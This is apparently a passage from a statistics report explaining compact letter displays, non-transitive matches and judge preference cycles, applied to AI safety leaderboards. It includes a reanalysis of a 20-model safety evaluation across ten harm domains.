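In the first row, A and C differ significantly, so they can't stay in the same column. Nothing so far separates either of them from B, D or E, so the algorithm splits the column into BCDE and ABDE. The second row separates A from D, which splits ABDE into ABE and BDE. The algorithm drops BDE because BCDE already contains all three models. In this example, each significant pair is in only one column when the algorithm reaches it. On a larger leaderboard, a pair may be in several columns, and the algorithm splits every column that contains it.

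Four columns remain at the end. Sorted by unsafe rate, they are AB, BC, CD and E, and they receive the letters a, b, c and d:

| Model | Unsafe rate | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | a |
| B | 7% | ab |
| C | 11% | bc |
| D | 14% | c |
| E | 21% | d |

The result always meets both conditions. It meets the second because the algorithm processes every significant pair, and once it has processed a pair, no column contains both models. Later steps only remove models from columns, so the two never share a column again. The result meets the first condition because a split separates only the pair that caused it. When the algorithm splits a column over A and C, any other pair in that column lacks at least one of those two models, so it stays together in the copy without that model. Deleting a column that lies inside another one separates no pair.

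*Simple Visualizations of Paired Comparisons*, by Graves and Piepho, presents real data with the same pattern of letters, from a study of five cholesterol treatments. Three were the same drug on different schedules (20 mg once a day, 10 mg twice, 5 mg four times), and the other two were different drugs. In order of increasing effect, the letters are a, ab, bc, c and d. The most effective drug is the only treatment that differs from all the others, like model E, though E's position is bad on a safety benchmark.

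### Sweeping out redundant letters

Insert-and-absorb can give a model a letter it doesn't need. Piepho's full method removes such letters in a further step called sweeping. The example above has no letters to sweep because every undecided pair shares exactly one letter.

Five other hypothetical models show what the step does. Their unsafe rates are 2% (V), 5% (W), 7% (X), 9% (Y) and 12% (Z), and the smallest significant gap is again 6 points. Only V and Y, V and Z, and W and Z differ significantly. The algorithm ends with the columns VWX, WXY and XYZ:

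| Model | Unsafe rate | Before sweeping | After sweeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 2% | a | a |
| W | 5% | ab | ab |
| X | 7% | abc | ac |
| Y | 9% | bc | bc |
| Z | 12% | c | c |

X shares the letter b with W and Y. But X also shares a with W and c with Y, so removing b from X changes none of the ten results. The b must stay on W and Y because they share no other letter.

In other cases sweeping can remove a letter from every model that has it, which shortens the whole display. But it must not remove a model's only letter. In the first example, model E's only letter is d, which no other model has. The two conditions concern only pairs, so they don't require E to have a letter, and a sweep that checked only those conditions would leave it blank. Piepho's SAS program, available from the University of Hohenheim, prevents this with a check that keeps a letter held by only one treatment. GraphPad's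 *Compact Letter Display*, a manual page for the graphing program Prism, states the convention that every group gets at least one letter.

Some software skips the sweeping step. The multcomp code sweeps twice, but multcompView's algorithm leaves the step out, according to its manual. emmeans' *Compact letter displays* explains that emmeans takes its letters from multcompView, so it doesn't sweep either. From the same test results, multcomp would give X the letters ac and multcompView would give it abc. Both displays are correct, so this kind of difference between two published tables doesn't mean that their tests disagreed.

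### Letter groups as cliques

The result is easier to picture as a graph, which is a set of points joined by lines. Each point is a model, and a line joins two points if the models are not significantly different. Each line joins only two models, whereas one of the old underlines could run under many. Among the first five models, lines join A to B, B to C, and C to D, while E is not joined to any of the other four.

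*Algorithms for Compact Letter Displays* (Gramm, Guo and colleagues, 2007) showed that choosing letters is the same task as clique cover, a known problem in computer science. A clique is a set of points that are all joined to each other. Each letter group has to be a clique because no two of its members may differ significantly. Together, the letters have to cover every line in the graph because every undecided pair needs a letter in common. A is joined to B and B to C, but A and C are not joined, so the three can't form a letter group.

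Before sweeping, the columns are exactly the cliques that no further model can join. The graph has only one such set of cliques, so the algorithm reaches the same columns whatever order it takes the significant pairs in. The result of sweeping, however, can depend on the order in which letters are removed, because removing one redundant letter can make another necessary.

The graph also makes it obvious that a letter display always exists. In the worst case, every line in the graph can have a letter of its own. Gramm and colleagues illustrate this with five treatments, t1 to t5, of which only three pairs differ significantly: t1 and t5, t1 and t3, and t2 and t4. The other seven pairs would need seven letters under this scheme. Four letters are enough:

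| Treatment | One letter per undecided pair | Four letters |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | ab | ab |
| t2 | acd | bd |
| t3 | cef | cd |
| t4 | beg | ac |
| t5 | dfg | cd |

(Finding the smallest possible number of letters can be very slow when there are many models.)

Underlines could not represent these results. Treatments t1, t2, t3 and t4 form a ring in which each differs significantly from the one opposite but not from its two neighbours. In any order, some underline would pass beneath a pair that differs significantly. A ranking by mean score has the same problem, but letters don't depend on the order.

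### When a letter group skips a model

In the first example, each letter covers an unbroken run of the ranking: A and B, then B and C, then C and D, then E. Before sweeping, this always happens when the same smallest significant gap applies to all pairs. If the best and worst models in a letter group are less than 6 points apart, any model ranked between them is less than 6 points from every member of the group, so it belongs to the group too.

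With a single threshold, the letters can also be found quickly by hand. The first run starts at the top-ranked model and extends down the ranking until the next model would be too far from the run's first model. Each lower model starts a run in the same way, and any run that lies inside an earlier one is dropped. For the five models, this leaves AB, BC, CD and E. The run containing only D is dropped because it lies inside CD.

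Sweeping alone can break a run, even when there is one threshold. In the example with V to Z, sweeping leaves the letter b on W and Y but removes it from X, which ranks between them.

Gaps also arise when the standard errors of the differences are unequal, and these gaps do carry information. The emmeans documentation has a good example, a simulation with seven treatments. The simulation drew between 14 and 29 observations for six of the treatments but only two for the seventh, F. It then applied Tukey's procedure, adapted for unequal numbers. By default emmeans uses digits instead of letters, so "12" beside F means that it belongs to groups 1 and 2:

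| Treatment | Observations | True mean | Estimated mean | Standard error | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 15 | 15 | 14.6 | 0.246 | 1 |
| E | 29 | 15 | 15.0 | 0.177 | 1 |
| D | 18 | 15 | 15.3 | 0.224 | 1 |
| G | 14 | 16 | 15.3 | 0.254 | 1 |
| A | 19 | 16 | 16.4 | 0.218 | 2 |
| F | 2 | 17 | 16.6 | 0.673 | 12 |
| C | 16 | 19 | 19.3 | 0.238 | 3 |

Group 1 contains B, E, D, G and F but skips A, although A's mean lies between those of G and F. G and A differ significantly at about 1.1 apart, but G and F do not, even though they are about 1.3 apart. The standard errors make the smallest significant gap about 1.0 for G and A but about 2.2 for G and F, because F's mean comes from only two observations and is imprecise. An underline from B to F would have passed under A and hidden four significant differences.

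The emmeans documentation calls such a gap "almost a gift" because it makes readers think about what the groups mean. A reader who thinks the treatments in group 1 are equal has to explain why A differs from G when F, which is even further from G, does not.

The letters reproduce the test results, including the wrong ones. This is a simulation, so the true means are known, and the display contains both a false positive and a missed difference. A and G have the same true mean of 16, so the significant difference between them is the false positive. B and F have true means of 15 and 17, but they share a group because F has too few observations for the test to detect the difference.

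On a safety leaderboard, standard errors could be unequal because one model has far fewer results than the rest, as OpenAI's o3 did in Gray Swan's contest after entering late. The variance of a safe/unsafe verdict also changes with the unsafe rate, but that alone doesn't create gaps in the letter groups. If all the models answer the same number of prompts and the evaluator uses independent z-tests, a model further down the ranking always gives a larger test statistic against the same rival, so the groups remain unbroken.

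Paired tests are a more likely cause, because the standard error of a paired difference depends on how many failures the two models share. Suppose three models answer the same 500 prompts:

- P fails on 20 of them (4.0%).
- Q, a compressed version of P, fails on the same 20 and on 15 more (7.0%).
- R, an unrelated model, fails on 36 (7.2%), only two of which P also fails.

P and Q have 15 discordant prompts, and Q fails on all of them. McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.00006. P and R have 52 discordant prompts, split 18 to 34, which gives a p-value of about 0.04. With three pairs, Holm's procedure requires the second-smallest p-value to be below 0.025, so P and R are not significantly different. Q and R, which are one failure apart, are not significantly different either. P therefore gets the letter a, Q gets b, and R gets ab.

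So a gap of 3.0 points is significant and a gap of 3.2 points is not, on the same benchmark with the same number of prompts. The letter a correctly skips Q, even though this looks like a mistake on a ranked leaderboard. P and Q fail on nearly the same prompts, which makes it much easier to establish that Q is worse than P.

### Reading a lettered table

Two models share a letter when the test did not find a significant difference between them. If they share no letter, the test found a significant difference, and the scores show which model did better.

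Schmidt, in *A5. Compact Letter Display (CLD)*, a chapter of an online statistics course, prints a lettered table together with the p-values behind it. The data are the weights of plants in a control group and two treatment groups. The means are 4.66 (a) for the first treatment, 5.03 (ab) for the control and 5.53 (b) for the second treatment. Only the two treatments have no letter in common, and theirs is the only adjusted p-value below 0.05:

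| Pair | Shared letter | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Control and treatment 1 | a | 0.391 |
| Control and treatment 2 | b | 0.198 |
| Treatment 1 and treatment 2 | none | 0.012 |

The control is labeled ab because the test could not separate it from either treatment, not because it belongs to a third category halfway between a and b.

Sharing two letters means no more than sharing one. In a six-group example from GraphPad's manual, the starved wild-type cells have the letters B and C. The published p-values imply that the GPP5 cells in normal culture also have both letters, and the p-value for that pair is 0.49. The starved wild-type cells share only B with the GPP7 cells in normal culture, but the p-value for that pair is higher, at 0.95. The number of shared letters depends on which other groups each group in the pair matches, so it doesn't measure similarity.

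The letter "a" can go to either end of the ranking, depending on the software, so it isn't a grade. Piepho's SAS program gives "a" to the largest mean unless the user changes the setting, so on a table of unsafe rates the least safe model would get it. emmeans sorts the means in ascending order and gives its first symbol to the smallest. An evaluator who publishes letters should probably put "a" at the safe end, since readers will expect it there, but the display means the same thing either way.

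The letters also require a test of every pair, as GraphPad notes. If a company tests each of ten new models against its old one but not against each other, it has results for only 10 of the 55 pairs and cannot infer the rest.

Readers need a caption to know what the letters mean. Schmidt quotes the wording that Piepho recommended in a later article, from 2018: "Means not sharing any letter are significantly different at the chosen significance level." This wording describes the pairs for which the test found a significant difference. Schmidt advises against captions saying that means with the same letter "are equal" or "do not differ", because the test establishes neither.

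The style manual of the American societies for agronomy, crop science and soil science (ASA–CSSA–SSSA) is less strict. Its *Chapter 5. Tables* offers two model captions. One follows Piepho's form, and the other says that means with a letter in common are not significantly different. Both are true of a correct display and name the test and the significance level. But the second puts the undecided pairs first, and a hurried reader can easily misread "not significantly different" as "not different".

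A caption for the table of models A to E could read: "Models not sharing any letter have significantly different unsafe rates (Tukey's test, family-wise error rate 5%)."

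## Why can two models each match a third and still differ from each other?

In the table of models A to E, B (7% unsafe) shares one letter with A (4%) and another with C (11%), but A and C share no letter. Reading a shared letter as "equally safe" leads to a contradiction, because if A equals B and B equals C, then A must equal C.

Equality is transitive, meaning that if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. Many relations aren't transitive. For example, two people can each live within a mile of the same school but nearly two miles from each other. Two models match if a test found no significant difference between them. Matching isn't transitive either, and the emmeans documentation warns that readers who treat it as equality will end up contradicting the test results.

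### How far apart the outer two can be

Suppose that one smallest significant gap, t, applies to every pair. If B matches both A and C, each of those two gaps is below t, so

gap(A, C) ≤ gap(A, B) + gap(B, C) < 2t

In the example, t is 6 points and the two gaps are 3 and 4 points. Neither reaches 6, but their sum does. The outer gap could have been anything below 12 points. Each further step in a chain adds another t, so the matches between A and B, B and C, and C and D guarantee only that A and D are less than 18 points apart. (They are 10 apart.)

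If the pairs have different thresholds, the limit is the sum of the two thresholds, which can be very loose. In the emmeans simulation, the imprecise treatment F matched both G and A. The thresholds for those two pairs add up to about 4.3, while a gap of about 1.0 was enough to separate G from A.

The three results for A, B and C are also compatible as statements about the true unsafe rates. Tukey's procedure gives a 95% interval for each true difference, which runs from t below the measured gap to t above it:

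| Pair | Measured gap | Interval for the true gap |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 points | −3 to 9 |
| B and C | 4 points | −2 to 10 |
| A and C | 7 points | 1 to 13 |

True rates of 4%, 7% and 11% fit all three intervals, but three equal rates don't, because the last interval excludes zero. If A and C really differ, B can't equal both, so the test must have missed a real difference between B and at least one of them, though the letters don't show which.

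### Large gaps are easier to detect than small ones

The test is more likely to detect a large gap than a small one, so it can miss some differences and find others. Take three models, J, K and L, with true unsafe rates of 4%, 7% and 10%, and suppose the standard error of the difference is 2 points for each pair. (About 325 prompts per model would give roughly that error if the results were independent.) The gaps between J and K and between K and L are then 1.5 standard errors each, and the gap between J and L is 3.

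At the 5% level, and without a correction for multiple comparisons, a measured gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. Measured gaps scatter around the true gap with a standard deviation of one standard error, so the power is

P( Z > 1.96 − true gap / standard error )

where Z is a standard normal variable. (The formula leaves out the tiny chance of a significant result in the wrong direction.) For J and K, or K and L, this is P(Z > 0.46), or about 32%. For J and L it is P(Z > −1.04), or about 85%. The most likely result for either neighbouring pair is therefore a match, and the most likely result for the outer pair is a significant difference.

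The chance of getting all three results at once is not the product of the separate probabilities, because K's score enters both neighbouring gaps. If K happens to score too close to J, it also scores too far from L. With that dependence included, the possible displays have these probabilities:

| Significant differences | Letters for J, K, L | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| J–L and one neighbouring pair | a, b, b or a, a, b | 54% |
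| J–L only | a, ab, b | 27% |
| None | a, a, a | 12% |
| All three pairs | a, b, c | 4% |
| One neighbouring pair only | a, b, ab or ab, a, b | 2% |

All three true rates differ, so only the pattern a, b, c is entirely correct, and it appears about one time in 24. The pattern a, ab, b appears more than a quarter of the time because K's true rate is exactly halfway between the other two and the benchmark has too few prompts to separate it reliably from either.

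More than half the time, the display shows two separate groups, with K placed with either J or L purely by chance. This is arguably the most misleading outcome, because no model has two letters and the reader can't see that the three are evenly spaced.

Correcting for multiple comparisons means models must be further apart in the ranking before a test is likely to distinguish them. With 20 models and the Bonferroni threshold for 190 pairs, a gap has to exceed about 3.65 standard errors to be significant. If neighbouring models are 1.5 standard errors apart, the power to distinguish them falls to under 2%. Power falls to 26% for models two places apart and reaches 80% only for models three places apart. A long leaderboard with closely spaced scores will therefore have many models that match several neighbours on both sides.

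More data has the opposite effect. With four times as many prompts, the standard error halves, so J and K are 3 standard errors apart and J and L are 6. In the uncorrected tests, the chance of separating all three models rises from 4% to about 70%, and the chance of a, ab, b falls from 27% to about 0.3%. If two models had exactly the same true rate, no number of prompts would separate them except by a false alarm. A large enough benchmark would still separate both from any third model with a different rate, so the matches would be transitive.

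### Why tiers cannot reproduce the results

Many readers would prefer tiers to letters: a few non-overlapping groups, with each model in exactly one. An exact tier list would put two models together if they match and apart if they differ significantly. For A, B and C no such list exists, and the proof is short:

1. A matches B, so they must be in the same tier.
2. B matches C, so they must be in the same tier.
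3. B is in only one tier, so A and C are in that tier too.
4. But A and C differ significantly, so they must be in different tiers.

Being in the same tier is transitive but matching isn't, so tiers can't always represent exactly which models match. They can if the leaderboard has no triple like A, B and C, because each model then forms a tier with everything it matches. The letters show which case applies. In such a triple, the middle model needs one letter to share with A and a different one to share with C. If there is no such triple, insert-and-absorb gives every model exactly one letter, so each letter marks a tier.

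When exact tiers are impossible, a tier list has to make at least one of two errors. It can merge models that differ significantly, which hides a finding, or separate models that the test did not show to differ, which reports a finding that nobody made. There are only five ways to sort A, B and C:

| Tiers | Merged despite a significant difference | Separated without one |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | A–C | none |
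| AB, C | none | B–C |
| A, BC | none | A–B |
| A, B, C | none | A–B, B–C |
| AC, B | A–C | A–B, B–C |

Which error matters more depends on the reader. A hospital choosing a chatbot would probably object to the merger because it groups a model with a demonstrably higher unsafe rate with a safer one. The developer of C would object to losing a contract to B over a difference the data don't establish.

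For all five models, the best tiers are AB, CD and E, which misreport one of the ten pairs, B and C. (The count is higher in the real evaluation in the next section.) Starting a new tier only where two neighbouring models differ significantly is a shortcut that does much worse. It puts A, B, C and D in one tier because each matches the next, yet three pairs in that tier differ significantly, including A at 4% and D at 14%.

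### Sugar in coffee

Psychologists and economists have studied the same pattern in people's preferences. Standard theories of preference assumed that indifference, when a person prefers neither of two options, is transitive. Luce dropped that assumption in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956).

*Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (Suzuki, 2010) quotes his counterexample, which uses 401 cups of coffee. The first cup contains one cube of sugar, each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, and the last contains five cubes. A person who prefers one cube to five will be indifferent between any two neighbouring cups, since nobody can taste a hundredth of a cube. If indifference were transitive, that person would also be indifferent between the first and last cups. *What If Utility Functions Do Not Exist?* (Roberts, 1970)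 concludes that indifference may be more like closeness than equality.

Luce's alternative rests on the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change that a person can detect. In the version with one fixed threshold, due to Scott and Suppes, each option x has a value u(x), and a person prefers x to y exactly when

u(x) > u(y) + δ

where δ is the just-noticeable difference. Luce called a preference relation with this structure a semiorder. A leaderboard with one smallest significant gap has the same structure: u is the measured safety score, δ is t, and "prefers" becomes "is significantly safer than", or "beats" for short.

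Scott and Suppes also found conditions that identify a semiorder without any reference to values. For a finite set of models, suitable values exist exactly when these three conditions hold:

1. No model beats itself.
2. If W beats X and Y beats Z, then W beats Z or Y beats X.
3. If W beats X and X beats Y, then for any other model Z, either W beats Z or Z beats Y.

The third condition is the 2t limit in another form. If W beats X and X beats Y, then W and Y are more than 2t apart, so no model can be within t of both.

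Unequal standard errors can break these conditions. In the ring of four treatments from Gramm and colleagues, only opposite treatments differ significantly. This violates the second condition whichever treatment in each opposite pair scores higher, so no set of scores with a single threshold could produce this pattern.

According to Suzuki, the just-noticeable difference began as a statistical idea, and Luce offered a non-statistical analogue with a sharp cut-off. In one respect a leaderboard is closer to the original idea, because its cut-off is sharp only for the measured scores, and a difference between true scores is detected with some probability, as it was for J, K and L.

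#### Indifference as a graph

The graph in the previous section uses a line to join each pair of matching models. Roberts (1968), in *On the Compatibility Between a Graph and a Simple Order*, used lines between points in the same way to represent indifference. He asked when the points can be arranged in a row so that, if a line joins two points, every pair of points in the stretch from one to the other is also joined. He showed that such an order is essentially unique if it exists.

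If a graph comes from a single threshold, the order of the scores is always an order like this. Mathematicians call such graphs indifference graphs. In these graphs, every clique that no other model can join is an unbroken run of the ranking, like the letter groups before sweeping.

When standard errors are unequal, a suitable order may still exist but differ from the order of the scores. Model P (4.0% unsafe) differed significantly from its compressed version Q (7.0%), but the unrelated model R (7.2%) did not differ significantly from either. The only order that fits these results, apart from its reverse, is P, R, Q, which puts R in the middle even though it has the highest unsafe rate.

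Joining every two models whose error bars overlap with a line produces an interval graph. Indifference graphs are the interval graphs that can come from bars of equal length. As Ardévol Martínez, Rizzi and colleagues recount, Roberts proved in 1969 that an interval graph is of this kind exactly when it contains no star with three leaves, meaning one point joined to three others that have no lines between them.

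On a leaderboard, such a star would be one model that matches three others, all of which differ significantly from each other. A single threshold t can't produce a star, because the three scores would have to span more than 2t to differ from each other, but can span at most 2t if they are all within t of the fourth. A star therefore points to unequal precision, and the first thing to check is whether the model at its centre has far fewer results than the rest.

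### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Language models that serve as judges sometimes violate transitivity in a more serious way, by preferring A's reply to B's, B's to C's, and C's to A's. Every pair has a winner, but "better than" is not transitive. This can happen when a judge sees two replies side by side and picks one. It can't happen on a leaderboard that gives each model its own safety score, because the significantly safer model of a pair always has the better score, and scores can't form a cycle.

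Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for such cycles in AlpacaEval, which tests instruction following rather than safety. GPT-4-Turbo compared the replies of three models at a time, seeing each pair in both orders. Its preferences violated transitivity on 4.0% of instructions when the three models were far apart in quality, and on 8.5% when all three were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences violated it on 21% to 23% of instructions, however far apart the models were. Choosing at random for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than chance.

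The cycles came partly from position bias, a tendency to favour a reply because it is shown first or second. The order of the replies affected GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences on more than 96% of instructions. But GPT-4-Turbo also produced some cycles on instructions where the order made no difference. Xu and colleagues attribute these to the judge's hidden criteria, which can favour A over B, B over C and C over A when the replies are of similar quality. Both judges are old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones.

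Cycles are easy to confuse with non-transitive matches because both are most common among models of nearly equal quality. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) and *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) both cite earlier findings that cycles become more frequent as the alternatives get closer. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that most of a judge's measured inconsistency often comes from the comparisons that matter least for recovering the right ranking.

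A judge that can declare ties may tie A with B and B with C but prefer A to C. This is the coffee pattern, and it requires only that the judge can't detect small differences. *TrustJudge* (2025) measures non-transitivity as the share of all groups of k replies that contain either this pattern or a cycle, so a high figure doesn't by itself show that a judge's preferences are cyclic.

#### Why more data may not remove a cycle

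Some cycles are only noise. If a judge picks almost at random between similar replies, averaging over many instructions removes most of the cycles. This probably helps explain why Xu and colleagues found no cycles among the overall win rates of 20 models when GPT-4-Turbo judged every pair in both orders. A few cycles appeared when it judged each pair only once, in a random order.

A cycle can also be a stable feature of the judge. Suppose a benchmark has three equally large categories of prompts, and a judge consistently ranks three models' replies as follows:

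| Category | Judge's order, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C, A |
| 3 | C, A, B |

A beats B in categories 1 and 3, B beats C in 1 and 2, and C beats A in 2 and 3, so each winner does better on two-thirds of the prompts. With 30 prompts, every pair splits 20 to 10, which is not significant (p is about 0.10). With 300 prompts, every pair splits 200 to 100, and p is far below one in a million. The extra prompts make the cycle more certain, whereas they would have separated the matched pairs among J, K and L.

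A ranking cannot show a cycle like this. Many automated benchmarks rank models by how often they beat one fixed baseline model. With A as the baseline, C wins 67% of its comparisons and B wins 33%, so C ranks above B. With C as the baseline, B wins more often than it loses and A does not, so B ranks above A, even though A beats B head to head. Xu and colleagues used each of their 20 models as the baseline in turn, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. Some of those changes may be due to chance differences between closely matched models.

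They recommend testing every pair and fitting a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates one strength for each model from all its wins and losses. This raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 95.0% to 96.4%. But the estimated strengths do not reveal a cycle. In the example with three categories, every model wins half of its comparisons, so all three get the same strength.

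Letters don't show the cycle either. Separate tests of the three pairs on 300 prompts would give the models the letters a, b and c, which look like a clear order from best to worst. Tests on the Bradley–Terry strengths would give all three models the letter a. Evaluators should therefore check the pairwise results for cycles before assigning letters based on side-by-side judgements.

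## What would letters show in a real safety evaluation?

Contreras (2025) evaluated 20 models on ten kinds of harm, which the paper calls domains. The paper gives the result of every pairwise comparison between domains, but for the models it gives only averages, standard deviations and an overall test. These are enough to reconstruct the pairwise comparisons between models. Contreras assigned no letters, so the letters and tier lists below, along with the whole reanalysis of the models, were calculated for this report from the published figures.

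### How the evaluation worked

Contreras used Aymara AI, a platform that turns written safety policies into test prompts and grades the replies. The platform generated 250 prompts in ten domains, including self-harm, hate speech and copyright violation. Twenty commercial models answered all of them between 21 May and 9 June 2025. (Newer models have since replaced most of the 20, so their letters illustrate the method and are no guide to what to buy now.)

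The AI model that generated the prompts also judged whether each reply was safe. A second AI system then checked whether the judge had applied the policy consistently across models' replies, and found 24 prompts where it had not. Contreras dropped these, leaving 226 prompts (20 to 25 per domain) and 4,520 verdicts.

A human rater graded 226 of the replies without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with the judge on 93% of them. The published precision and recall imply that the judge flagged about 9 of the 146 replies the human considered safe and missed about 7 of the 80 unsafe ones. That is decent for an automated judge, but the human graded only about 11 replies per model, too few to show whether the judge was stricter with some models than with others.

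The evaluation reduces to 200 safety scores, one for each of the 20 models in each of the ten domains. A model's overall score is the average of its ten domain scores. Contreras compared domains by treating the 20 models' scores in each domain as separate results, and compared models by treating each model's ten domain scores the same way.

### Letters for the ten domains

Contreras ran Tukey's procedure on all 45 pairs of domains. Each confidence interval in the published table extends about 16.2 percentage points to either side of the measured difference, so two domains differ significantly only if the gap between them exceeds about 16.2 points. This is true of 25 pairs and not of the other 20.

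Because one threshold serves for all pairs, the letter groups are unbroken runs of the ranking. The first run starts at Misinformation and extends down to Self-Harm, since the next domain, Copyright, is 19.1 points below Misinformation. The second starts at Malicious Use and extends to Copyright, and the third runs from Hate Speech to Child and Animal Abuse. A run starting at Illegal Activities would add nothing, because it lies inside the third. Continuing to the bottom gives six letters:

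| Domain | Average safety score | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 95.7% | a |
| Malicious Use | 91.8% | ab |
| Hate Speech and Bias | 91.1% | abc |
| Illegal Activities | 84.6% | abc |
| Self-Harm | 79.5% | abc |
| Copyright Violation | 76.6% | bc |
| Child and Animal Abuse | 75.0% | cd |
| Sexually Explicit | 60.0% | de |
| Unqualified Professional Advice | 53.8% | e |
| Privacy and Impersonation | 24.3% | f |

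Software that sweeps out redundant letters would print ac instead of abc for Hate Speech, Illegal Activities and Self-Harm.

Two of the 20 matches missed the threshold for separation by only about 0.05 points, with an adjusted p-value of 0.0516. Misinformation and Self-Harm are 16.14 points apart, and so are Hate Speech and Child and Animal Abuse. The Self-Harm average comes from 440 replies (22 prompts to each of 20 models), so each verdict moves it by 0.23 points. One more "unsafe" verdict would have separated Self-Harm from Misinformation and changed the letters, and the judge disagreed with the human on about 7% of replies.

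The letters also make it easy to check the paper's summary of its table. The summary describes two tiers, with Misinformation, Malicious Use and Hate Speech in the top one. It correctly states that these three do not differ significantly from each other, but Illegal Activities and Self-Harm do not differ significantly from any of them either, so the tests don't justify leaving those two out. A reader would naturally assume that all the other domains did worse than the top tier, but the tests establish this for only some of them.

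The paper incorrectly states that Privacy and Impersonation, in the bottom tier, scored significantly lower than every domain except Unqualified Professional Advice and Sexually Explicit. In the paper's table, Privacy is 29.4 points below the first and 35.7 below the second, and both adjusted p-values round to 0.0. Privacy differs significantly from all nine other domains. The two supposed exceptions do not differ significantly from each other, which may explain the mistake. It is hard to notice in a list of 45 rows, but easier with letters, because Privacy is the only domain with an f and has no other letter.

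The letters don't show why Privacy scored so badly. One of its prompts asked for lyrics presented as a snippet from Adele's next album, and the judge marked Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply as unsafe because it complied. Contreras notes that developers may consider such requests creative or satirical. Privacy's f might therefore reflect a disagreement about policy as much as a failure of safeguards.

### The best possible tier list

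No tier list can reproduce these results exactly, because there are domains like Child and Animal Abuse, which matches both Hate Speech and Sexually Explicit although those two differ by 31 points. The best that tiers can do is this:

1. Misinformation, Malicious Use, Hate Speech, Illegal Activities, Self-Harm, Copyright, Child and Animal Abuse
2. Sexually Explicit, Unqualified Professional Advice
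3. Privacy and Impersonation

This list gets 41 of the 45 pairs right. It merges three pairs that differ significantly: Misinformation with Copyright, Misinformation with Child and Animal Abuse, and Malicious Use with Child and Animal Abuse. It also separates Child and Animal Abuse from Sexually Explicit, although the test did not find a difference between them.

No other list does better. Any tier list must misreport at least one pair in a chain like models A, B and C, where the middle item matches both others but those two differ. If two chains have no pair in common, they can't share an error either, so the number of such chains is a minimum for the number of errors. The results contain four chains that share no pair:

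| First domain | Matches both others | Last domain |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Hate Speech | Child and Animal Abuse |
| Malicious Use | Illegal Activities | Child and Animal Abuse |
| Misinformation | Self-Harm | Copyright |
| Child and Animal Abuse | Sexually Explicit | Unqualified Professional Advice |

Every tier list therefore misreports at least four pairs, and the one above misreports exactly four.

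Computer scientists call this task cluster editing. The goal is to turn the graph of matches into separate cliques by adding or deleting as few lines as possible. Adding a line puts two domains that differ in the same tier, and deleting one puts two that match in different tiers. The best tier list here adds three lines and deletes one. The argument about chains is also standard. Li, Pilipczuk and Sorge (2019) use the same minimum of one change per chain in *Cluster Editing parameterized above modification-disjoint P₃-packings*.

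The number of separate chains doesn't always equal the smallest number of errors. Li and colleagues proved that even deciding whether the two are equal is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Froese, Kellerhals and colleagues (2026) say in *Parameterizing Cluster Editing by the Number of Deletions* that the two are usually close in practice, and the best programs for the problem rely on this. With ten domains, the chains are easy enough to find by hand.

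### Why all 20 models get the same letter

The models' average scores range from 86.2% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 52.4% for Command R. Contreras first ran an analysis of variance to test whether the averages differ by more than chance would explain. The test statistic, F, is the variation between the models' averages divided by the variation expected from chance, so an F well above 1 is evidence that the models really differ. Here F was 1.68, which is just significant (p = 0.04). Contreras then compared every pair of models with Tukey's procedure and found no significant differences.

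These two results are compatible. The F test uses all 20 averages together, so it can detect a moderate spread among many models even when no two models differ significantly. A letter display uses only the pairwise comparisons, so all 20 models would get the letter a.

The paper doesn't print the 190 comparisons between models, but its standard deviations show how far they were from significance. Averaging the squares of the 20 standard deviations gives a mean squared error of about 635. With ten results per model, the smallest significant gap under Tukey's test is about 40.6 points, which is more than the 33.8 points between the highest and lowest scores on the leaderboard. To differ significantly from Claude Haiku 3.5, a model would have needed a score below 46%.

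The threshold is so large mainly because the analysis counted the differences between domains as chance error. Contreras blames the small sample of ten scores per model, and a larger sample would help. Contreras also rightly warns against concluding that the models are equally safe.

Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 45.5% in Privacy and Impersonation, 41 points below its own average. A test based only on this model's scores would therefore make its behaviour look erratic and its average imprecise. But no other model scored higher in that domain. It was hard for all the models, and that difficulty has no bearing on which model is safer.

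This mistake is easy to make with standard tools. *Quantitative Image-Based Validation Framework for Assessing Global Coronal Magnetic Field Models* (2025), a solar physics paper, describes the usual form of Tukey's test, which estimates error from the variation within each group, and runs it with a function from SciPy, a popular scientific library. That function takes a separate list of results for each group, so it cannot account for the fact that the third number in every list comes from the same domain.

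### Taking out the differences between domains

Treating the domains as blocks solves this by removing differences in domain difficulty from the error term. This is a repeated-measures analysis with domains in place of prompts.

The published figures are enough for this. The squared standard deviations of the models' scores give the total variation within models, and the domain averages show how much of it comes from the domains. What is left is the new error:

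| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within models, as published | 114,400 | 180 | 635 |
| Differences between domains | 86,000 | 9 | 9,550 |
| Remaining error | 28,400 | 171 | 166 |

About three-quarters of what the original analysis counted as chance error was simply the difference between easy and hard domains. (As a check, the same method reproduces the paper's F of 1.68 for the models and comes within 0.1 of its 37.37 for the domains.)

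With the smaller error, F for the models rises from 1.68 to about 6.4, and p falls from 0.04 to far below one in a million. The smallest significant gap falls from 40.6 points to about 20.7. Mandujano Reyes found a smaller gain on exam questions, where F for six models rose from 2.90 to 4.45 once the analysis accounted for all six answering the same questions. The gain is larger here because the domains are so unequal, with averages from 24% to 96%.

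About 31 of the 190 pairs of models now differ significantly, and the models fall into five overlapping letter groups:

| Ranks | Average safety scores | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 86.2%, 86.0% | a |
| 3–5 | 85.6%, 85.5%, 85.3% | ab |
| 6 | 83.1% | abc |
| 7–10 | 78.8%, 78.5%, 77.4%, 75.5% | abcd |
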